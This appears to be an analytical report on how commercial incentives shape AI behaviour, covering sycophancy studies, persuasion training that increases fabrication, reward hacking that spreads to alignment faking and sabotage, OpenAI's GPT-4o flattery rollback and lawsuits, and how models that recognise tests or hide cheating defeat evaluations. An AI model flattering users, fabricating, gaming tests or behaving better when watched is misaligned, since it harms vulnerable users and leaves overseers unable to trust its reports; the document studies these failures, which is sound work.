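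They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done. People who talked to the supportive chatbot rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

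These people gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to make amends. A developer that trains on ratings, or keeps whichever version brings users back, would therefore tend to make its model more sycophantic without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can quickly learn to satisfy such a preference during training. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 suggests that this can also happen in a commercial product.

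Cheng and colleagues' comparison probably exaggerates how much people like flattery. The instructions for the live chats, given in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, required the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so participants may have been avoiding a scolding as much as enjoying praise. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. They also measured what people said they would do after one conversation, not whether they came back. A chatbot that disagreed tactfully might lose few customers or none.

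Users might also reward honesty more if they could see its benefits sooner. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that retention targets and usage-based pricing favour whatever pleases a user in the next reply. The benefits of good advice, such as fewer regrets or a better relationship, may take weeks to appear, and by then it is hard to tell which reply produced them. They want developers to offer an optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. This is a proposal rather than an experiment, and it would require companies to follow up with users long after a conversation ends.

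### Adding a penalty for dishonesty

If a commercial reward makes a model less honest, a developer can try to reduce the reward for dishonesty. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without such a penalty. The experiment, the closest follow-up to Moloch's Bargain, used criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913, a setting in which lies are easy to spot.

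A small model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. Another model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting. The prosecutor had three turns, and its reward was almost entirely the increase in that probability. A claim about the evidence counted as a fabrication if it had no basis in the list.

With a sceptical juror who started at a 10% probability of conviction, the smallest model raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points after it. Fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. The fabrication also carried over to tasks outside the training, including persuading a buyer to view a house. The effect was much larger than the one El and Zou found, probably because the training directly rewarded each gain in persuasion and the juror was hard to convince.

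The model could earn the reward without lying, because honest methods, such as a logical argument, also tended to persuade the juror. But the training did not favor these methods over lying.

Some of the fabrications may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether particular invented claims were true, and found that the models got worse at recognising the false claims as training went on. Teaching a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. The best results came from combining written guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest methods. With all three, the small models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

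The penalty works in training much as damages do in court, and both are weaker when harm goes undetected. Shavell's remedy for companies that often escape paying for harm is to divide the damages by the chance of being caught. Engineers could increase a training penalty in the same way, but a model may learn to lie in ways that escape detection. If a checker catches 90% of invented witnesses but only 10% of exaggerated quotations, a bigger penalty could teach the model to exaggerate quotations instead of inventing witnesses. Something like this happened in Williams and colleagues' booking task, where filtering out lies taught the model a subtler way to avoid a bad rating.

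Commercial training doesn't always make behaviour worse. Llama produced less disinformation after El and Zou trained it to win likes. *Learning to Sell* (2026) trained a model with 30 billion parameters to earn profits for a seller with several products and buyers. The model earned more than much larger general-purpose models, which tended to accept early deals at low margins, and it was better at matching buyers with products. It kept this advantage with new kinds of buyers and new price ranges. This commercial goal made the model less agreeable, whereas training on user ratings tends to make models more agreeable. Higher profits and better matching don't show whether the model was honest with buyers.

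### When cheating spreads

Developers also sell models that write software, and often train these models by rewarding code that passes tests. A model can earn the reward by interfering with the tests instead of solving the problem, which is a form of reward hacking. Learning to do this makes a model a worse programmer, but the greater worry is that it could also make the model less trustworthy at other tasks.

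In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to fake agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, although the training had rewarded none of these directly.

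Ordinary safety training made this model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own. MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. With the third remedy, called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. A likely explanation is that rewarding cheating teaches a model to break rules in general only if the cheating is against the rules.

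The permission may have to be given during the training that rewards cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried giving it beforehand, by training a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then practised on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. The documents did not stop the wider misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide such misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

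A developer could also introduce cheating by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) trained models on example solutions to a number puzzle, 1% of which contained cheating. That was enough for the models to learn to cheat, and later training by reward strengthened the tendency and spread it to other kinds of task. Developers often train new models on the answers of older ones, so a small amount of cheating in an older model's answers could have a large effect on the new model.

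Another possible defence is to give a model a good character before training it for profitable skills. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They first trained it to follow a short constitution, which required it to avoid harm, be honest and never game a test. The constitution also included preferences for certain cheeses and American companies, because such preferences are easy to measure. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

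One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. After 60 steps of training, the original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests had risen from 8% to 82%, while the character-trained models had reached 60%. After 120 steps, the character-trained models had almost caught up. A second experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks, and the character-trained models learned to cheat as well.

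When the researchers continued to reward adherence to the constitution on other prompts, the share of harmful answers rose more slowly, to 65% after 120 steps. This additional reward did not reduce the cheating.

After learning to cheat at programming, the character-trained models still cheated less than the original model on written tasks, such as composing a thank-you note to be graded by a crude formula. But the character training also made them more likely to excuse their harmful answers by first arguing that their rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". They did this in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. Automated monitors also caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating.

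This test is harsher than most commercial training because it rewarded the model specifically for breaking its rules, while a sales target conflicts with honesty only some of the time. The results still suggest that a developer can't train a model to have a good character once and then ignore what later rewards encourage.

### Telling a model about an incentive

Telling a model what is at stake would be much cheaper for a company than retraining it. The company could, for instance, add a line to the instructions saying that honesty is part of the model's performance score. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested how six leading models responded to such incentives in 13,590 scenarios, without retraining the models.

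In some tasks, the instructions only emphasized a goal the model already had. In others, such as a bargaining game in which two models divided 100 tokens, the incentive changed the payoffs. Each model stated how much it valued the tokens and received a share in proportion, so it could get more by exaggerating. Some versions of the game also subtracted a penalty for exaggerating. When the penalty was larger than anything a model could gain, five of the six models almost stopped lying. The sixth, Meta's Llama 3.3, hardly changed.

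Extra emphasis usually had much less effect. In a sales task where models answered a buyer's factual questions about a product, stronger sales incentives barely changed how often they misled the buyer. Product quality mattered far more, because honest answers about a defective product would lose the sale. Clear rules also had more effect than incentives, and all six models largely obeyed an explicit ban on misleading the buyer.

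Zaman and colleagues conclude that stating an incentive has little effect unless the reward or the structure of the task also changes. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because they tested the two kinds of incentive in different tasks and warn that effect sizes can't be compared directly between tasks. The averages also don't show differences between models. In an email-sorting task, the stated incentive had little effect on four models but a clear effect on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.

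The payoffs in the bargaining game were also hypothetical. The models weren't retrained, so they could learn about a penalty only from the text they were given. The game therefore shows that most of these models can work out when lying won't improve their payoff, but not that a penalty would give them a lasting disposition to be honest. A model that is honest only because of a penalty may lie when it sees none.

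Zaman and colleagues also ranked the models by how much they manipulated others in each of five tasks, and the rankings were almost unrelated. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. A regulator or insurer that tested models on one task would therefore learn little about how manipulative they would be in another.

### From small experiments to commercial models

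Commercial developers train their models far more elaborately than these researchers did. Each of El and Zou's training runs took an hour or two on a single chip and rewarded only popularity. Developers usually combine many rewards, including some for accuracy and safety. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which way a commercial reward pushes a model than of how far it will move a finished product. MacDiarmid and colleagues came closest to a developer's training, but they chose tasks they knew were open to cheating and told the model how to cheat.

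It's unclear whether larger models would do better or worse. They may more reliably follow instructions to be honest, but they may also be better at working out what a particular user wants to hear.

El and Zou's experiment rewards models for making a sale but leaves out most of the later consequences that are supposed to keep sellers honest. The simulated shopper, played by GPT-4o mini, picks a pitch and has no further role. One of the trained models described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. A real buyer who received a plastic case could return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. El and Zou suggest that training on feedback from real people might reduce the harm, because people can use outside knowledge to punish false claims.

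Those costs would change the model only if the company could trace them to particular replies and include them in its training. An experiment could test this by letting simulated buyers sometimes discover a false claim later, lowering the model's reward when they do, and varying how often this happens. If the model became honest only about things buyers can check, that would be evidence that liability for discovered harm does little to prevent false claims about things they can't check.

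Commercial goals can also come from a developer's customers, because businesses can pay to retrain some commercial models for their own purposes. El and Zou used OpenAI's service to retrain GPT-4o mini. OpenAI judged training on election messages unsafe and rejected it, but allowed them to train the model to sell products and win likes. A customer's sales training can therefore follow the developer's safety training, and the developer controls the result mainly through what it allows customers to do.

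## How ChatGPT became a flatterer, and what changed it

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so heavily. No other public case shows as much about how a company's commercial goals affect a model's behaviour. OpenAI published its own account of the training. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the decisions behind the training and draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

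### The update that users preferred

OpenAI started as a research non-profit, and its staff did not always care how many people used its products. Nick Turley, who joined in 2022 and now runs ChatGPT, wanted to track usage. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. Turley told the newspaper that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

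According to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima, researchers also showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. People inside OpenAI credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

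A new signal can have this effect even if nobody changes the old ones. When accuracy counted for 70% of the score, the blunt answer in the earlier example scored 0.78 and the flattering one 0.69. If engineers add a thumbs-up signal that also measures how much users like an answer, with a weight of 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.96 and the blunt one 0.93.

Engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users. A version that staff called HH clearly won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

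The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The difference matters because managers are more at fault for overruling a specific warning than a vague one. In both accounts, OpenAI released HH because the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI has called that the wrong decision.

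The tone team had no measurement to weigh against the A/B test results. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's own rules for its models, the Model Spec, also prohibited flattery, as Fortune pointed out at the time. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this outcome when one part of a job is measured and another isn't.

### Three days of ridicule

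OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users began to mock it almost immediately. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Another asked whether he was one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and the chatbot told him he might be closer to that than he realised.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The circumstances favoured a fast response. The fault was obvious to anyone who used the chatbot, many of the people complaining were enthusiastic customers, and OpenAI had an older model ready to restore.

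The older model, which dated from late March and which staff called GG, also flattered users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further. The ridicule therefore led OpenAI to remove the worst flattery but leave a milder kind in place for hundreds of millions of people.

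The milder flattery may have been more dangerous, since fewer people noticed it. Adam Raine, whose parents later sued OpenAI, died on 11 April, two weeks before HH came out. The versions of GPT-4o that he talked to had caused no public outcry. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These reports don't establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. OpenAI did not see the scale of the problem because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and nobody was searching conversations for signs of distress.

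In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it would help less with a user who grows dependent on the chatbot and stays satisfied with it for months.

### Pressures and responses

Over the next ten months OpenAI changed ChatGPT several times, under pressure from journalists, customers, competitors and courts.

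| Date | Pressure | OpenAI's response | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–28 April 2025 | Users mock the HH update | New system prompt, then a return to GG | New instructions, then an older model |
| 7 August 2025 | News reports of users' delusions | GPT-5, a less flattering default model | Retraining |
| August 2025 | Users protest at losing GPT-4o | GPT-4o restored for paying customers | Reversal |
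| From 26 August 2025 | The Raine family sues | Parental controls and alerts | Safeguards around the model |
| 3 October 2025 | The lawsuit and more news reports | Updated GPT-5, crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks | Retraining and safeguards |
| October 2025 | Competition, and users who find GPT-5 cold | "Code Orange" and a choice of personalities | Usage target and new settings |
| 13 February 2026 | More lawsuits, and few remaining users | GPT-4o retired | Model withdrawn |

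The second column lists what was happening at the time of each response, but those events may not have caused it. Work on several of these changes began well before their release. In June 2025, for example, Johannes Heidecke, the head of OpenAI's safety systems, was already showing colleagues his team's plans for protecting vulnerable users.

Only GPT-5 and the October update involved training a model to behave differently. Retiring GPT-4o protected users by taking a bad model out of use.

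### How much the model changed

GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o by OpenAI's own measurements. The GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, reported that sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users in early A/B tests. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5. The A/B results are more useful because OpenAI didn't script those users' conversations.

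Outside researchers also found an improvement. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the user's condition. But it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises but still struggled with users who felt addicted to chatbots.

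OpenAI went further with the October update, working with more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal replies or graded the model's answers. It also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in three kinds of conversation, then measured the results in three ways.

| Kind of conversation | Unsatisfactory replies in live use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Replies that passed an automated test, August and October | Undesired replies found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
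|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | Down 65% | 27%, then 92% | Down 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | Down 65%, partly through added safeguards | 77%, then 91% | Down 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | Down about 80% | 50%, then 97% | Down 42% |

The automated tests suggest a much larger improvement than the clinicians found. In conversations about psychosis and mania, the share of replies that failed the tests fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% drop, while clinicians counted only 39% fewer undesired replies. One would expect the clinicians to find the larger drop, because they compared the new model with GPT-4o, and GPT-5 was supposed to be safer than GPT-4o even before the update.

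The clinicians and the automated grader assessed different conversations, so their figures are not strictly comparable. But the automated grader scored replies against the same guides that OpenAI used to train the model, and a model can get better at matching those guides than at helping a person in crisis. The clinicians are better judges of whether a reply would help, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

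All three measures show an improvement, which the outside researchers had already seen in GPT-5. This is good evidence that OpenAI made its model safer in the conversations it had chosen to study. Vasan's finding about long conversations suggests that the improvement was weaker in situations that are harder to test. OpenAI has since estimated that its models stay more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations, which it also wrote itself.

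### Customers who wanted the flatterer back

Many users disliked the safer model. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, but users protested so strongly that it quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers. Some users said that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

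By October the discontent had become a business problem. Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, writing that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. That month Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers could choose a personality such as "quirky" or "friendly", and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations.

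The same measure that had helped HH win its A/B test was therefore a company-wide target again within six months. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and watches whether users return because it shows that they find ChatGPT useful. This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because a count of returning users doesn't distinguish people who find the chatbot useful from people who can't stop using it. In late 2024 OpenAI and MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use chatbots more, but either way a target for daily use rewards the company for keeping these heavy users.

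Commercial pressure continued. In December Altman declared a "code red", and OpenAI delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT (Fortune (2025)). The company still missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Users' affection for GPT-4o was also influencing how OpenAI designed its models again. OpenAI has said that it took account of feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (Fortune (2026)). A warm model need not be sycophantic, and those models had more safeguards than GPT-4o.

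Advertising could add a different pressure, because an advertiser pays for attention or sales whether or not the answer was good for the user. The December delay shows only that OpenAI thought improving the chatbot was more urgent than earning advertising revenue. A researcher could test whether advertising changes answers by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads and comparing how often the replies favour a sponsor or prolong the conversation. That would detect a direct effect but miss a slower one, in which the company trains every model to hold users' attention because attention now earns money.

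### Reputation or liability

The rollback came four months before the Raine family sued, and GPT-5 came out 19 days before, so neither can have been a response to that lawsuit. The fastest correction and the first big retraining both followed bad publicity and user complaints, which supports Polinsky and Shavell's view that customers often do more than courts to make companies careful.

Fear of liability may still have contributed. In Shavell's theory, the threat of a lawsuit influences behavior in advance. In October 2024, lawyers sued Character.AI in what they describe as the first wrongful-death suit of this kind against an AI company, so OpenAI had reason to expect similar claims six months before the rollback. However, neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention legal risk when explaining the April decisions, though both describe users' reactions at length.

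Reputation was also an unreliable guide to what needed fixing. It worked within days on flattery that everyone could see and laugh at, but took months to work on the encouragement of delusions, which happened in private conversations with a small share of users. Progress there began only after people wrote to Altman and journalists found the victims. OpenAI had earlier warnings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In 2020 OpenAI staff had watched users of Replika, an app for making AI friends that ran on the company's technology, become attached to their companions.

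The retirement of GPT-4o is the change that liability explains best. To Vima's reprint reports that lawyers suing OpenAI credit their cases with forcing it. People briefed on the decision said that OpenAI had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. But OpenAI also had little revenue to lose by then. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune put at about 100,000 people. If all of them had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost about $24 million a year. In August 2025, when many more people wanted the model, the company gave in to them within days and kept GPT-4o available for another six months, during which more families sued.

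This history can't show what OpenAI would have done if nobody had been able to sue it. Publicity, lawsuits, competition and the company's own research overlapped for most of the period. The lawsuits generated publicity, so even a change made to protect the company's reputation might not have happened without them. The employees who spoke to journalists may also have had reasons to make their own teams look wise. It is fairly clear that OpenAI made its model less sycophantic within months of deciding to, and that it had not made this a priority before the embarrassment of April 2025.

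### Character.AI

Character.AI offers a partial comparison. Its app lets people talk to invented characters, and many of its users have been teenagers. The first lawsuit over a death came in October 2024, and another family sued in Texas that December. By November 2025, the two law firms behind the first case represented five more families in court, according to their petition in the California cases against OpenAI.

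In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a drastic step for a company with so many young users. This was a safeguard rather than a change to the model, since adults could still talk to the same characters. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that the company has since settled. A settlement compensates the families who sued, but no court decides which features of the chatbot were defective, so other developers learn little about what to change.

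Character.AI acted only after a lawsuit, while OpenAI made its first changes before one. Liability is therefore a more likely cause in Character.AI's case, but the company waited a year to act, and by then politicians and journalists were also criticising it. A ban on minors appeals to a company facing such claims because it removes the plaintiffs a jury would pity most and is a precaution that a court can easily observe.

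### The cases against OpenAI

In February 2026 a California judge joined 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', into one proceeding and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported joining the cases and the Raine family opposed it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The families who asked for coordination say several features made ChatGPT dangerous, including its memory for intimate details, humanlike manner, sycophancy and tendency to prolong conversations. All of these can encourage people to use a chatbot more.

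By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. His family alleges that ChatGPT presented itself as a mentor in philosophy, romanticised death and did not end the conversation when he spoke of suicide. If the allegations are true, a serious failure persisted after GPT-4o's retirement and at least two rounds of retraining. One case can't show whether such failures have become rarer.

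OpenAI has defended itself on several grounds:

- **Cause.** In the Raine case OpenAI argues that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Its filing says that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used the chatbot, and that he told it other people had ignored his cries for help (Insurance Journal).
- **Context.** OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family's original complaint quoted selectively from his chats.
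- **Product or service.** OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside the stricter rules for defective products.
- **Foreseeability.** A woman sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

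The last two defences would affect incentives beyond these cases. If ChatGPT counts as a service, families will mostly have to prove negligence. If a developer can escape liability because it didn't know about a danger, it has less reason to look for one. OpenAI now searches conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, which protects users and also makes it harder for the company to say it could not have known.

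In 2025 a federal court held that the Character.AI app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it (Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). An age check is clearly part of the design. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because engineers produce it through their choice of reward signals but users encounter it only as words. If courts treat it as expression, strict liability would press developers to change a chatbot's other features but not its character.

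States have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, on 1 June 2026, and its attorney general wants to hold Altman personally liable. Eight more followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of deception for calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa brings a separate claim over how the company tested its autonomous agents.

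A company can answer a charge of deception by making its product safer or by making fewer promises about it, and the second is much cheaper. State lawsuits could therefore lead to more careful marketing but no change to the models, unless the states also win orders that specify how a chatbot must behave.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has the same choice to make. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. According to Axios, Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed. Developers rarely draw that connection in public. But Anthropic was describing a possibility, and a company that warns of a risk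 has reason to describe it broadly.

### Measurements across companies

So far, newer models do no better than older ones on outsiders' tests of sycophancy, at least for everyday flattery. They should do better if public embarrassment and lawsuits have made chatbots in general less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted the sycophancy of many companies' models against their release dates, and found that every model gave people more considerations in favour of their view than against it. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, and there has been no significant trend since 2024.

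The study's baseline chatbots, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, were on average more sycophantic than 64.8% of the models tested. Because that average combines a model from before the scandal with one from after it, it can't show how much OpenAI improved. It also concerns ordinary disagreements, while OpenAI worked hardest on users in crisis, and a company can make its chatbot much safer for someone with delusions while leaving it inclined to agree with everyone else.

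Google's Gemini models became more sycophantic and then recovered. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested three generations and found average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The rise was small by the usual statistical standards and concentrated in particular models and kinds of question. The latest generation was statistically indistinguishable from the first. Sycophancy seems to vary from one version to the next, as one would expect if it is a side effect of training for other things, so the successor to a model with a low score may be more sycophantic.

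Pressure from the user also matters. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) asked four companies' models about the care of people with dementia, including practices that involve deceiving the patient. A good answer met seven criteria, such as mentioning the risks of deception and suggesting honest alternatives. The researchers asked their questions in five ways, the last of which put the most pressure on the model to go along with the plan.

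| Model | Criteria met, first version | Criteria met, last version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 6.0 | 0.2 |

On the last version, Mistral's model gave largely uncritical help with carrying out the plan. GPT-5 did best throughout, though it too lost three of its seven points. Four models and one subject are too few to show that lawsuits explain GPT-5's lead, even though OpenAI has faced far more of them over vulnerable users than the other three companies have. OpenAI had also been publicly humiliated over flattery before it released GPT-5 and before any of these lawsuits, which could also explain the result.

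## Failures that testing does not reveal

Flattery was fairly easy to work on because it appears in ordinary conversations and engineers can provoke it at will. Other faults are so rare, or depend on such unusual circumstances, that a developer can test for them sincerely and find nothing. Training can also teach a model to show a fault less often without removing it. A developer with every reason to make its model safe may therefore still release an unsafe one.

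### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses and its developer runs n independent tests. The chance that none of the tests shows a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

which is 5% when np is about 3. A developer that sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model 100 million times, that is 30,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need about 300 million clean tests.

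*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no cases. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its result is good evidence that sabotage isn't common in the situations tested. The true rate may be very low or zero, but no number of clean tests can show that sabotage never happens.

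The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a developer runs 100 scenarios 100 times each, and whether the model fails depends mostly on the scenario, the 10,000 tests may provide little more information than 100 independent tests. The failure rate could then be as high as 3%. Tests that don't resemble real use can miss a fault, as general tests missed the manipulation of a few susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

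A developer is more likely to find failures if it concentrates its tests on difficult situations. If a set of hard tests provokes failures 100 times as often as ordinary use does, 10,000 tests without a failure imply an upper limit of about 3 in a million on the failure rate in ordinary use, at 95% confidence. But the developer has to know which situations are difficult.

Tests can miss rare failures. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into another organisation's systems, or about one for every 47,000 runs. At that rate, a developer that ran 10,000 tests would have about an 81% chance of seeing no incidents.

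The incidents were rare mainly because the models were rarely given a security exercise that sent mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic had never tested its models in that situation. When it later simulated the conditions behind the incidents, the worst-performing model took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs.

### Models that recognise a test

Clean test results are even weaker evidence of a low failure rate if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model fails at rate p in use, but recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Its failure rate in testing is p(1 − r), so n clean tests show only that p is below about 3/(n(1 − r)). If the model recognises 90% of tests, 10,000 clean ones are consistent with a failure rate of about 3 in 1,000, or 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. If the model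 recognises every test, the developer learns nothing about p from any number of them.

A model can behave more cautiously in tests than in real work without planning to deceive anyone. Training may have rewarded caution on tasks with certain features, and those features may be more common in tests.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse, because it may reason that nothing it does there will hurt anyone. Tests would then exaggerate the danger, unless the model sometimes mistakes real work for a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI finding that a model showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. The paper recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

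### Hiding a fault instead of losing it

Once engineers train a model on its test results, a good score becomes weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose a coding model can solve 80 of 100 tasks honestly and can pass the other 20 only by cheating. Engineers give one point for each task passed and deduct two each time they notice cheating. An honest model scores 80, a model that cheats openly on the other 20 tasks scores 60 after losing 40 points, and a model that cheats on them unnoticed scores 100.

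The penalty works against open cheating, but a model that hides its cheating still scores higher than the honest model. If cheating gained no extra points, both would score 80, and the developer couldn't tell them apart by score.

Discarding a model that fails a test is safer in this respect than training it until it passes. Suppose that six in ten training runs produce an honest model, three produce an open cheater and one produces a hidden cheater. If the developer discards the open cheaters, six of the remaining seven models are honest. If it retrains them instead, they might all become honest, leaving nine honest models out of ten, or they might all learn to hide their cheating, leaving four hidden cheaters. All ten would pass the test in either case. But discarding a model can waste a very expensive training run, so a developer under commercial pressure will usually prefer to retrain.

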